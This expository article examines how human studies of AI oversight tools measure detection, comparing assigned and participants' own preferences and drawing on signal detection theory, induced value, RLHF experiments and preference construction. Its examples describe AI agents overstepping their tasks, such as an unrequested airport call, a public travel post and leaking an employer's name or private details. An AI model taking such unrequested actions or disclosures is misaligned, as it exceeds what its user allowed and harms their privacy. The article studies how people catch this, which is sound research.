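# Assigned and Genuine Preferences in Human Studies of AI Oversight Tools

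## What the two study designs measure

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person by operating other software, such as reading email, filling in forms or buying tickets. An oversight tool is any interface or procedure that helps a person check, approve or stop what an AI system does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes three kinds in current use for agents. The user approves each action as it comes up, a model reviews the actions automatically, or the user writes rules in advance, such as never letting the agent delete anything.

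Researchers test such tools by having people watch an agent that sometimes does the wrong thing and counting how often they catch it. This measures only part of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening where necessary, and judges it by how much it reduces harm. Besides detecting errors, people can reduce harm by taking over when the system fails, or by working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone.

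To count how often people catch an agent doing the wrong thing, researchers need a standard for what is wrong. For some tasks, almost everyone shares that standard. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output sometimes contained silent defects, which would be defects no matter who had requested the code. Much of what agents do for people lacks such a widely shared standard. An action is misaligned if it goes against the preferences the agent should be serving, so someone has to decide what those preferences are. In some studies the researchers stipulate them, and in others the researchers ask participants what they want and score their performance against their answers. The two designs may not measure the same thing.

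### One trip, two answer keys

Suppose an agent books travel for a user who dislikes early flights, will pay up to $60 to avoid a connection and does not want their employer's name shared. That description is a preference profile. In a study with assigned preferences, the participant reads the profile of this user, whom they have never met, and then watches the agent work. The agent pays $45 extra for a nonstop flight out, which is within the user's limit, but the participant should flag the $90 extra it pays for a nonstop flight back. The participant should also flag it when the agent enters the employer's name on the hotel's form to get a corporate rate, even if the discount looks like a good deal.

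A study could instead drop the profile and ask the same participant, before the agent starts, how they like to travel. This person might get up at five anyway, be willing to pay at most $20 to avoid a connection, and not mind sharing their employer's name. The hotel form would then be acceptable and the $45 nonstop would be a mistake, even though the agent did exactly the same things on the same screen.

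Many studies fall in between, assigning a task but letting participants judge it by their own preferences. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, gave each of 300 people one of six imagined situations, such as a book editor posting literary news on Facebook, along with invented data. Participants wrote a message, compared it with an agent's version, and only afterwards rated how harmful it would be to disclose each sensitive item. The researchers treated those ratings as each person's true preferences. In the travel case, researchers using this design would assign the trip but not the participant's feelings about the employer's name.

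Yan's study also assigned a task, but it separated whether the task required an action from whether the participant wanted the assistant to take that kind of action automatically, only after asking, or never. These can conflict. For example, a task may require paying for an airport ride, while the participant wants the assistant to ask first. Yan counted successes and failures only by what the task required.

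Whatever the source of the preference, a study of this kind runs through the same steps:

1. The researchers assign a preference or elicit one from the participant.
2. They turn it into an answer key, the list of which agent actions count as misaligned.
3. The participant holds the preference in mind.
4. The participant inspects what the agent did or proposes to do.
5. The participant flags each action or approves it.
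6. The researchers compare those decisions with the key and compute a score.

The source of the preference matters most in the first three steps. Participants working from a profile have to remember the $60 limit, while those guarding their own money don't have to memorise anything. Making the answer key takes judgment in both designs. For example, the traveller dislikes early flights and connections, but the profile doesn't specify whether a 6 a.m. nonstop is better than a 10 a.m. flight with a connection. The researcher can decide this when preferences are assigned, but when they are elicited, that decision may be wrong about the person, and errors in the key then affect the score.

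### Hits, false alarms and the response criterion

Suppose the agent takes 40 actions, 20 of which are misaligned according to the key. A participant flags 16 of the 20 misaligned actions and 4 of the 20 acceptable ones. The hit rate, the share of misaligned actions flagged, is 80%. The false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable actions flagged, is 20%.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions made on uncertain evidence, turns these two rates into a measure of how well the participant tells the two kinds of action apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The idea is that every action gives the participant some impression of wrongness. Misaligned actions give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary and the two sets overlap. In the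 simplest version both follow a normal curve with the same spread. The participant flags an action when the impression passes some threshold, the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion below it. With hits at 80% and false alarms at 20%, the two values are 0.842 and −0.842, so d′ is about 1.68. The criterion is minus the average of these two values. Here it is zero, which means the participant does not lean towards flagging or approving. Georgeson works through the same figures in *Sensitivity and Bias*, using the example of imaginary doctors looking for tumours.

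A second participant flags 19 of the 20 misaligned actions and 10 of the 20 acceptable ones, for a hit rate of 95%, a false-alarm rate of 50%, a d′ of about 1.64, and a criterion of −0.82. This participant tells good bookings from bad ones no better than the first, but flags more of both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. Percent correct can also mislead. Georgeson's doctors are right 80% of the time, and so is a machine with 98% hits and 38% false alarms, but the machine's d′ is 2.36.

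A hit rate alone is hard to interpret because participants' criterion for flagging can shift for reasons unrelated to skill, including what they stand to gain or lose by flagging.

Studies often contain few misaligned actions, and a participant who catches all of them has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of misaligned actions. Yan's participants faced seven actions that went beyond the task, so someone who blocked all seven would have a corrected hit rate of 7.5 out of 8, or 94%.

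Yan reports both the blocking of overreach and the completion of required actions, because a tool could block more overreach just by blocking more of everything. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the required actions. Treating those averages as if they came from one person gives a d′ of roughly 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.66. Judged by the study's answer key, these participants distinguished overreach from required actions fairly well and leaned heavily towards approval.

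### What a miss means

That lean has more than one possible explanation. Of the 34 people in Yan's approve-everything group, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Under the answer key, both actions are overreach, so all 37 approvals count as misses. But the prompts described each action in plain language, and it is unlikely that nearly everyone overlooked the call. Many probably thought it was harmless or even helpful, and others may have lost track of what the task included, but their approvals are scored the same way.

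Two quantities are conflated here: how well people check actions against a known standard, and how well they protect what they themselves value. Approving the airport call is an error by the first measure, because the task did not include the call, but it may have been right by the second.

Checking against a known standard is worth measuring in its own right, since compliance officers do it, as do secretaries booking a manager's trip. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which participants validated information that an AI had extracted, a task where their personal tastes presumably mattered little. But for someone whose own agent is booking their holiday, the relevant measure is how well they check its choices against their own preferences, and that can only be inferred from a study with assigned preferences.

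Assigned preferences could make oversight look either easier or harder than it is. They could make it look easier because participants have just read an explicit profile that lists what to look for. People acting on their own preferences may never have decided how much they would pay to avoid a connecting flight, and may not think about their employer's name until it is already on the form. Zhang and colleagues' survey did not mention privacy until participants had chosen between two messages, and 48.0% preferred the agent's version or thought both were good, although the agent's version leaked more. More of them would probably have noticed if they had first read an instruction to keep certain facts private. Assigned preferences could also make oversight look harder, because participants can forget the $60 limit in someone else's profile, and a stranger's 6 a.m. departure does not annoy them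 the way their own would.

### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity concerns whether a score measures what researchers take it to measure. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* that reading a score as "alignment" requires an explicit definition of the construct and evidence for that reading. Detection scores need the same support. A d′ of 1.68 from the travel profile is decent evidence of how well participants check, but much weaker evidence of how well they protect themselves, even though the calculation is the same. Researchers also cannot rely on asking participants how well they did. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the programming experiment, participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects.

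Internal validity is how well a study can show that the tool caused any difference in what people catch. Assigned preferences help because every participant is scored against the same answer key, with the same number of misaligned actions. When participants bring their own preferences, one traveller may have nine misaligned bookings to find and another only two. Randomly assigning participants to tools evens this out on average, but the results are noisier.

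Yan's study illustrates a threat to internal validity. After the initial random assignment, recruitment continued only for the group that wrote its own rules, so the people in it might have differed from the rest. In the full sample, that group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. Among participants from the randomised phase alone, the gap was 25.0 points, so late recruitment does not explain the result. This check does not address whose standard the key should contain, and even a perfectly randomised experiment can measure the wrong quantity if its key contains the wrong standard.

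External validity is whether a result carries over to other people and circumstances. Yan's participants supervised one scripted day online, with no real money or data at stake. Whether a finding about the travel profile holds for a secretary at work is a question of external validity, because the participants and the secretary both check against someone else's standard. People supervising their own trips check against their own standard, so applying the finding to them changes the quantity being measured as well as the setting, and a larger or more varied sample would not fix that.

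### Levels and comparisons

Studies of oversight tools support two kinds of claim. One is an absolute rate, such as "people catch 80% of misaligned bookings." The other is a comparison, such as "people catch more with tool A than with tool B," which can be true even if the measured rates for both tools are wrong.

Researchers who use driving simulators have long worked with this distinction. Spyridakos, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioural Validity of Driving Simulators for Prototype HMI Evaluation*, call a simulator absolutely valid when its measurements take the same values as on the road, and relatively valid when differences between conditions run in the same direction as on the road. For relative validity, many researchers also require the differences to be the same size. A carmaker needs only relative validity to find out which of two dashboard designs keeps drivers' eyes off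 the road for longer, but it needs absolute validity to show that a design meets a fixed limit on glance time.

The same can happen in the travel study. For example, participants using the assigned profile might catch 80% with tool A and 65% with tool B. The table gives three results that a study of the same tools might produce if participants used their own preferences.

| Tool A, own preferences | Tool B, own preferences | What carries over from the assigned study |
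|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | The ranking and the size of the gap |
| 60% | 55% | The ranking only |
| 60% | 62% | Neither |

If assigning preferences distorts the results for each tool, the distortion cancels out in a comparison only if it affects both tools equally. Some tools make this unlikely. A tool that displays the assigned profile beside every booking saves participants the effort of remembering it, but people acting on their own preferences have no profile to remember. A tool that displays the question "Do you want the hotel to know where you work?" could greatly help someone who had not considered the matter and barely help someone who had read about it in an assigned profile two minutes earlier.

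*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a test of an interface that spells out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. On question-answering tasks, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on accuracy. This result doesn't show what would happen when the requirements exist mainly in the user's head. Spelling them out might help more, or it might make the agent's wrong guess look authoritative.

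Driving simulators have a mixed record of reproducing real driving. The review chapter *Simulator Validity* concludes that behaviour in simulators approximates behaviour on the road without exactly replicating it. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 direct comparisons with real driving. Simulators achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them and produced invalid results in a third. More realistic simulators were not reliably more valid. These proportions do not transfer to studies of assigned preferences, because pretending to drive differs from pretending to dislike early flights, but they are a reason to test relative validity before relying on it.

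More direct evidence comes from the messages that participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues wrote without the agent. These messages disclosed on average 15.7% of the sensitive information when scored by each writer's own harm ratings, and 26.5% when scored by general privacy norms fixed in advance. The choice of standard also changed some of the rankings. By participants' own ratings, people posting about an upcoming trip leaked slightly more than people posting as a therapist (23.3% against 21%), but by the general norms the therapists leaked far more (38.5% against 24.7%). Part of this is built into the scoring, since a participant who rated nothing as harmful counted as leaking nothing. Changing whose standard is used can reverse a comparison even when the behaviour is the same, although this comparison is between situations and does not prove that a ranking of tools would also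 reverse.

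## How a preference can be assigned, and what payment does

Giving a participant the travel profile tells them what the user wants but gives them no reason to want it too. Experimental economists had the same problem when testing theories of markets. Those theories start from what a good is worth to each buyer, which nobody can observe directly. So economists began paying participants in a way that made a good worth to them whatever amount the experimenter chose.

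### Induced value

Vernon Smith called assigning a preference through payment "inducing value". Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, argued that the decisions of suitably motivated people in a laboratory can help test theories of the wider economy, and he extended the theory in 1982. To make a participant value a worthless token at $3, an experimenter can promise to buy it back for $3 once trading ends. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then pay up to $3 for the token and no more. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much the participant likes money.

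Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, pointed out that ordinary economies work this way too. A share in a company is valuable because it gives the holder a claim to money, and nobody would have reason to buy Chrysler stock without that claim.

The method works only under certain conditions. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on Smith's 1982 article, lists four that concern the payments themselves:

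- **Nonsatiation:** participants always prefer more of the reward to less.
- **Saliency:** the reward depends on what participants do, in a way they understand.
- **Dominance:** the reward is large enough to outweigh other motives, such as avoiding effort.
- **Privacy:** participants know only their own payoffs, so they don't try to help or beat each other.

An unpaid written profile meets these conditions poorly. If the study pays everyone the same fee, participants may want more money, but they can't earn it by applying the profile. Healy gives a show-up fee as an example of a reward that is not salient. Someone who approves the $90 nonstop earns the same as someone who flags it, so no reward outweighs boredom or the participant's own opinion that a nonstop flight is well worth $90. The privacy condition is easy to meet, since a person working alone doesn't see anyone else's payoffs.

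A researcher could turn the travel profile into induced values by putting a dollar amount on each preference. For example, a nonstop flight could be worth $60 more to the user than a connection, a departure before 8 a.m. could cost them $40, and sharing their employer's name could cost them $35. Participants would start with a bonus and gain or lose 5 cents for every dollar that an approved action gains or costs the user. Blocking an action would leave the bonus unchanged. Approving the nonstop that costs $45 extra would earn a participant 75 cents, and approving the one that costs $90 extra would lose them $1.50. If the corporate rate saves $10 on the hotel but requires sharing the employer's name, approving it would lose them $1.25.

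This schedule also settles cases that the written profile left open. At equal fares, a 6 a.m. nonstop beats a 10 a.m. flight with a connection by $20. But the schedule also changes the preference about the employer's name. The user in the profile didn't want it shared, and now a $50 hotel discount would make sharing it acceptable. If the researcher means to prohibit sharing it entirely, the deduction has to be larger than any discount the agent could find.

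Smith had reservations about how well payment controls what people value. Trading and thinking both take effort, which the experimenter doesn't observe. The payments fix the gross value of a decision, before subtracting this effort, but the experimenter doesn't know its net value to the participant. Smith called this a "principle of indeterminacy" and thought that good design could usually keep the indeterminacy small, for instance by paying traders a small commission on each transaction and making rewards large relative to the complexity of the task.

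In a study of oversight, the effort of checking could matter a lot. Suppose one booking in ten is misaligned and approving it costs the participant $1.50. For someone who would otherwise approve everything, checking a booking carefully is worth at most 15 cents on average. If the check takes a minute, that comes to at most $9 an hour. A participant might reasonably decide to skim, and the study would record this as a failure to detect misaligned actions.

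Smith thought that make-believe rewards could also be useful. People often enjoy doing well in a game, and if they enjoy a large imaginary profit more than a small one, the game influences their choices in the same direction as money would. But Smith expected results that rely on role-playing instructions to depend more on the experimenter, the group of participants and the complexity of the task. On this view, an unpaid profile might work well in one study and poorly in another.

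### Real and hypothetical payment

In surveys, people tend to say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and it led them to test whether payment matters when values are assigned.

In *A Comparison of Induced Value and Home-Grown Value Experiments*, Murphy, Stevens and Yadav (2010) had the same participants value goods with an induced value, which the experimenter assigns, and goods with only the home-grown value that participants brought with them. They compared the two for a private good, a public good and a publicly provided private good.

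According to *Do people always pay less than they say?* (Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues, 2011), Murphy and colleagues used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism for the private good, and participants voted in a referendum for the other two goods. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, a participant names the most they would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. The participant buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than the amount they named, so they do best by naming their true value.

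Murphy and colleagues found no evidence of hypothetical bias for any of the three types of good when values were induced, but when values were home-grown, hypothetical values were roughly double the actual payments for all three. The doubling is striking for the two goods that used a vote, because yes-or-no formats such as referenda tend to produce the smallest gaps between hypothetical and actual values, according to *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms*.

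Murphy and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from forming values, not from reporting them. A participant whose token is worth $3 only has to read the number, but someone who has never thought about buying a good has to construct a value on the spot, and may do so differently when they will have to pay.

If that is right, assigned preferences have one advantage, because an unpaid participant can read the $60 limit in the travel profile as easily as a paid one. Studies that elicit preferences are at greater risk of error. Someone who says they would pay $40 to avoid a connection might, if the doubling applied to them, really be willing to pay only $20. The answer key would then count a nonstop flight that costs $30 more as acceptable, when this person would have refused it.

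However, participants in these experiments only had to state a value. Supervising an agent takes much more effort, because the overseer has to keep several preferences in mind while searching 40 bookings for violations. Unpaid people may know the $60 limit and still not read the fortieth booking closely. The absence of hypothetical bias for induced values shows that people can report an assigned value without being paid, which is only part of what an overseer does.

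The evidence on home-grown values is also weaker than the doubling suggests. Jacquemet and colleagues knew of only one study, the one by Murphy and colleagues, that compared induced and home-grown values with everything else held constant. Most other experiments with induced values also find that the bias disappears. A 2004 auction experiment by Cherry and colleagues is an exception, but just four hypothetical bids produced the difference. With home-grown values, the bias may depend on who is asked. When Ehmke, Lusk and List ran the same referendum on bottled water in four countries, participants in the United States overstated their values, those in China and Niger tended to understate them, and those in France were the least prone to overstating.

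Jacquemet and colleagues then ran both kinds of auction. In the induced-value auctions, nine bidders competed for an unnamed good that each could resell to the experimenter for a private amount between 24 and 84 units of laboratory currency. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Some participants could convert their profits into euros, while others received a flat €10. In the home-grown auctions, people bid either real or hypothetical money to "adopt" a dolphin through a donation to the conservation charity WWF. Real and hypothetical bids differed only in the home-grown auctions.

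This fits with what Murphy and colleagues found, but it is not a second clean comparison, because a donation to protect dolphins differs from a resellable token in more than the source of its value. Also, only 36 people took part in the dolphin auctions, compared with 108 in the others. Jacquemet and colleagues traced the gap in the dolphin auctions to two causes. Hypothetical bidders ignored the limits of their budgets, while some real bidders felt trapped and bid zero to get out. If real payment can push bids below what people think the good is worth, researchers can't assume that the paid answers are the true ones.

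### Payoffs, base rates and the criterion

Payment also determines how much each kind of mistake costs. Both this cost and the share of actions that are misaligned affect the response criterion.

Signal detection theory identifies the best criterion for each case. Take the impression that a booking makes on the participant, and ask how many times more probable that impression would be if the booking were misaligned than if it were acceptable. This is the likelihood ratio. An ideal observer, who earns as much as possible on average, flags the booking when the ratio exceeds

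β = (share acceptable ÷ share misaligned) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The cost of an error here is how much less the participant earns by deciding wrongly than by deciding correctly. With the two normal curves from the previous section, the criterion is c = ln β ÷ d′. The hit rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a point on the curve back into a proportion.

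For an observer with a d′ of 1.68 who loses the same amount for either error, β is 1 and c is 0 when half the bookings are misaligned, which gives 80% hits and 20% false alarms. When only a tenth are misaligned, β is 9 and c is ln 9 / 1.68, or 1.31. The hit rate falls to Φ(−0.47), or about 32%, and the false-alarm rate to about 2%.

| Share misaligned | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | β | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
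|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Equal | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| A tenth | Equal | 9 | 32% | 2% |
| A tenth | Nine times as high | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Half | Nine times as high | 1/9 | 98% | 68% |

Catching 32% of misaligned bookings is the best this observer can do under those payoffs, even though it looks like poor oversight. Suppose 20 of 200 bookings are misaligned. An observer who kept the old criterion would miss 4 of them and raise 36 false alarms, for 40 errors. The ideal observer misses about 14 and raises about 3 false alarms, for 17 errors. Approving everything without looking would produce 20 errors, not many more than the ideal observer makes.

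So a study's hit rates apply to ordinary use only if the payoffs and the share of misaligned actions are similar, whether the preferences are assigned or genuine. A study needs enough misaligned actions to compute a score, and therefore probably contains more of them than people encounter in everyday use. Participants who know or guess this will flag actions more readily than they would outside the study.

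In an unpaid study, participants also have to decide for themselves how bad each kind of error is. One might treat the task as a search for errors and flag anything odd, while another might be reluctant to interrupt an agent that seems competent. The lean towards approval in Yan's approve-everything group corresponds to a β of about 3.3. An ideal observer would behave this way if, for example, actions that should be allowed and actions that should be blocked were equally common, and wrongly blocking an action was 3.3 times as bad as wrongly allowing one. Nobody knows whether Yan's participants saw the task this way, because the study didn't specify how bad each error was.

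A researcher who assigns preferences can set these costs by paying for correct decisions. This is harder with elicited preferences, because participants who are paid when their flags match their earlier answers can earn more by giving answers that are easy to apply, such as saying that they never want a connection at any price. The researcher could instead give participants the trip the agent books. The costs are then each participant's own and differ from one person to the next.

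### Teaching people a reward function

Some machine learning researchers teach participants a detailed set of values without basing their pay on it. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI systems on people's choices between examples of behaviour. An algorithm uses these choices to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each step or outcome a number. Normally nobody knows the participants' true reward function, so it is hard to tell whether the algorithm has inferred it correctly.

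In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) assigned participants a preference by telling them that the goal was the best financial outcome for a delivery van. Participants learned to drive the van around a grid, with points presented as dollars. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move lost 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin earned 1, and a roadblock lost 1. Participants practised on maps that each taught one or two of these rules, then saw 40 to 50 pairs of short drives and chose which drive in each pair they preferred.

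Participants received a flat $5 even if they chose the worse drive, so the study did not meet Smith's conditions for induced value. But it assigned a preference much more thoroughly than a written paragraph would, because participants had already played the game and seen how each rule affected their score.

Because the researchers knew the reward function, they could investigate how people used it. One possibility is that people prefer the drive with the higher total reward. Another is that they prefer the drive with less regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best available:

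regret = value of the starting position − (reward during the drive + value of the final position)

The value of a position is the highest total reward the van can still get from there. Suppose that each move loses 1 point, the van starts five moves from its goal, and reaching the goal adds no points. Two moves towards the goal lose 2 points and leave the van three moves from it, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two moves away from the goal also lose 2 points but leave the van seven moves from it, so the regret is 4. Both drives have the same total reward, but most people would prefer the one that gets closer to the goal.

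Regret predicted the participants' choices better than total reward did, with an average prediction loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model gave the choices people made a typical probability of roughly 57%, and the total-reward model gave them roughly 54%. The difference is real but modest, and neither model predicted individual choices very well. Without a known reward function, the researchers could not have calculated either quantity, and they could not have known whether a strange choice came from strange values or from a different way of applying ordinary ones.

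Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, recalls trying to explain this advantage to a prominent theorist. Smith had been comparing ways of funding public goods and knew from the payoffs which outcome was best. The theorist objected that an experimenter who already knew the best outcome could just impose it. Smith thought this missed the point, because an experimenter needs to know the best outcome to judge how close each method comes to it, and nobody knows it outside the laboratory.

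For oversight tools, a known reward function would also let researchers measure how much a mistake matters. Of the three actions priced earlier, the $45 nonstop gains the user $15, the $90 nonstop loses $30, and sharing the employer's name on the hotel form loses $25. Approving everything leaves the user $40 worse off, while perfect oversight leaves them $15 better off, a difference of $55. A participant who flags only the $90 flight saves $30 of that, or 55%, and one who flags only the hotel form saves $25, or 45%, although both have a hit rate of 50% and no false alarms. Knox and colleagues score their trained systems on a similar scale, where 0 is the result of acting at random and 1 is the best possible.

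All of this assumes that participants adopted the values they learned. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up using the same van game, shows that presentation can change people's choices even when the assigned values stay the same. The researchers tried to make participants judge drives by total reward or by regret. Displaying either number beside the drives moved choices towards it, although the researchers never told participants to use it. Training participants to calculate one of the numbers also moved their choices towards it. When they then played a different game with a new reward function, the training in total reward still had an effect, but the training in regret did not, possibly because it had tired them out.

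Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" also shifted choices slightly towards total reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect in this version of the game, though with only nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed one. In an oversight study, "Would the user want this?" and "Did the agent make a mistake?" might likewise produce different flags from the same profile. A tool that displays the price of every booking could also lead participants to judge by price, even if the user cares more about privacy.

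These experiments also excluded many participants. Knox and colleagues collected data from 143 people, then removed 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred a drive that hit a sheep, which left 50. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the wording experiment. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of the 19 people in the untrained group but only 1 of the 11 who learned to calculate regret.

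Excluding people makes sense when the aim is to learn how those who understand a reward function express preferences, but it would be a serious problem in a study of oversight. Someone who prefers hitting the sheep has failed to apply the assigned values, and in an oversight study that failure would be a missed misaligned action. If researchers dropped everyone who made such a mistake, the hit rate would describe only the people who were good at learning and applying someone else's preferences. In the first van experiment, they were about a third of participants.

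## Eliciting participants' own preferences, and what errors in the answer key do to scores

Participants who judge an agent by their own preferences have no profile to learn, so researchers don't have to exclude anyone for learning it badly. Instead, they have to find out what each participant wants and turn that into an answer key. This works if participants already know what they want and can report it accurately, which psychologists have long doubted.

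### Constructed and stable preferences

People often work out a preference only when someone asks for it, as the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*. Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people rank the same two options differently depending on how researchers ask.

In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players chose between two bets using chips worth 25 cents. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Players chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

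Slovic's explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people who have to name a price for a bet give more weight to how much they could win. When they choose between bets, the chance of winning matters more. Economists tried to get rid of these preference reversals with higher stakes and clearer explanations, but succeeded only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

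Reversals also occur without gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing, and filled it in so that the two were equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic concludes that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they match options in this way.

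In the travel study, a participant might say that avoiding a connection is worth $20, but then pick a nonstop flight that costs $45 more when shown both options. If the agent booked that nonstop, an answer key based on the stated amount would mark the booking as misaligned, while a key based on the choice would mark it as acceptable. Approving a booking is more like choosing a flight than naming a price, so the choice is probably the better guide here.

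In *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people as constructing preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. But Slovic's review applies this view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it doesn't follow that people have no settled preferences about anything. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that researchers had taken the idea too far and that lasting dispositions are common and important. *Preference construction and preference stability* counters that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences.

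Experience may explain much of the difference. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied how people form preferences about something new to them, annoying noises. In one experiment, 84 students earned points for listening to noises that varied in loudness, length and point value. In 20 practice rounds, some students read descriptions of the noises, some also heard them, and others chose which of two noises to hear. Some of the choosers had one plainly better option, while others had to trade points against discomfort. All the students then compared new noises in pairs. Preferences became stable fastest among those who had faced trade-offs. In two further experiments, making a choice, and making choices repeatedly, also increased stability.

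By this account, a frequent flyer's dislike of 6 a.m. departures is probably stable, because they have chosen such flights before and experienced the result. Few people have had to decide what it is worth to keep their employer's name off a hotel form, or whether an assistant may phone the airport without asking. Agents are new enough that many preferences about what they may do on their own are probably constructed. Even people with firm preferences may not have settled how to trade them off, as when someone firmly dislikes both early flights and connections but has no view on which is worse.

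The experiment with noises also suggests that careful elicitation changes the participants. Someone who has just made 20 choices between flights will have more settled preferences than an ordinary user who tells an agent to book a trip. Elicitation may therefore improve the answer key, but it makes participants less typical of the people who supervise agents.

### Four ways to ask

Researchers can ask about the same trip in several ways:

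| Method | What a researcher might ask the traveller |
|---|---|
| Written instructions | Tell the agent how you like to travel. |
| Choices | Would you take the nonstop for $245 or the connection for $200? |
| Value questionnaire | How much do you agree that companies should know as little about you as possible? |
| Graded variants | Which of these may the agent give the hotel: nothing about your work, your industry, or your employer's name? |

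Written instructions have the advantage that people already give them to agents. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared how well instructions and choices convey a preference. 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They could still view their earlier choices on the screen as they wrote. They then made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers gave the first 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another, and counted how often each correctly predicted the new choices. The agents' choices could determine a participant's bonus, which gave participants a reason to write useful instructions.

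An agent with no information about the participant was right 65% of the time. The instructions raised this to 71% and the choices to 74%. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as they came from the harder pairs.

The weakness seems to be in what people write, since text can convey the information. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's choices, an agent using them was right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while participants' own averaged 239. Researchers also can't rely on participants to pick the method that suits them. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, but only 56% of the people who did better with one method picked it, which is not significantly more than chance.

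If the new choices reveal what people really wanted, a key based on either method would be wrong about more than a quarter of these decisions. Some of those errors may arise because participants would have chosen differently if asked again. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices reached 75%, so Claude probably used most of the information in them. Lotteries are also an awkward test case, because researchers first found preference reversals with them. People may know their travel preferences better, but a trip has many more features that they could forget to mention.

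In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or what counts as a valid email address. In an experiment with 388 participants, the interviews often predicted people's later answers better than instructions or labelled examples did. Participants also reported that the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. This is useful for setting up an agent but is a problem in an oversight study, because a participant who has just answered a question about their employer's name knows to look for it on the hotel form.

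Choices have a different weakness, because each option bundles several features. In *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice*, some participants disliked having to accept features they disagreed with to get the option they preferred. A traveller who picks a cheap hotel with a corporate rate may want the low price but object to sharing their employer's name. Researchers can separate these preferences by varying price and disclosure independently over many choices, but this takes time and gives participants more practice.

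Graded variants show more directly what a person will and won't accept. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, used them to study what people would let an AI agent disclose. They wrote nine versions of a message for each of 60 situations, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifying information. In one situation, someone tells a mutual friend about a domestic violence survivor's new routine. The mildest version says only that a friend is settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing names her, describes where she jogs and says which support meeting she attended. Each of 169 participants took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about, and accepted or rejected every version in about ten situations.

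This produced 1,650 privacy boundaries. In 72% of them, the participant accepted some versions and rejected others. Participants rejected every version in only 13% of cases, even though the researchers had picked situations that violate general privacy norms. An answer key that treated every version as a leak would therefore have been wrong about most participants. One participant's answers also could not substitute for another's, since two people with the same situation and role agreed on 59% of the versions on average, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

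Guo and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire on their need for privacy. The scores predicted how people reacted to identifying details, but not how willing they were to accept messages overall. When a message about someone else fully identified that person, the estimated acceptance rate was 25% for participants with a fairly low need for privacy and 15% for those with a fairly high one. When the message identified nobody, the rates were 71% and 72%. Researchers can thus use a questionnaire to find differences between groups, but not to determine whether a particular traveller would mind a particular hotel knowing where they work.

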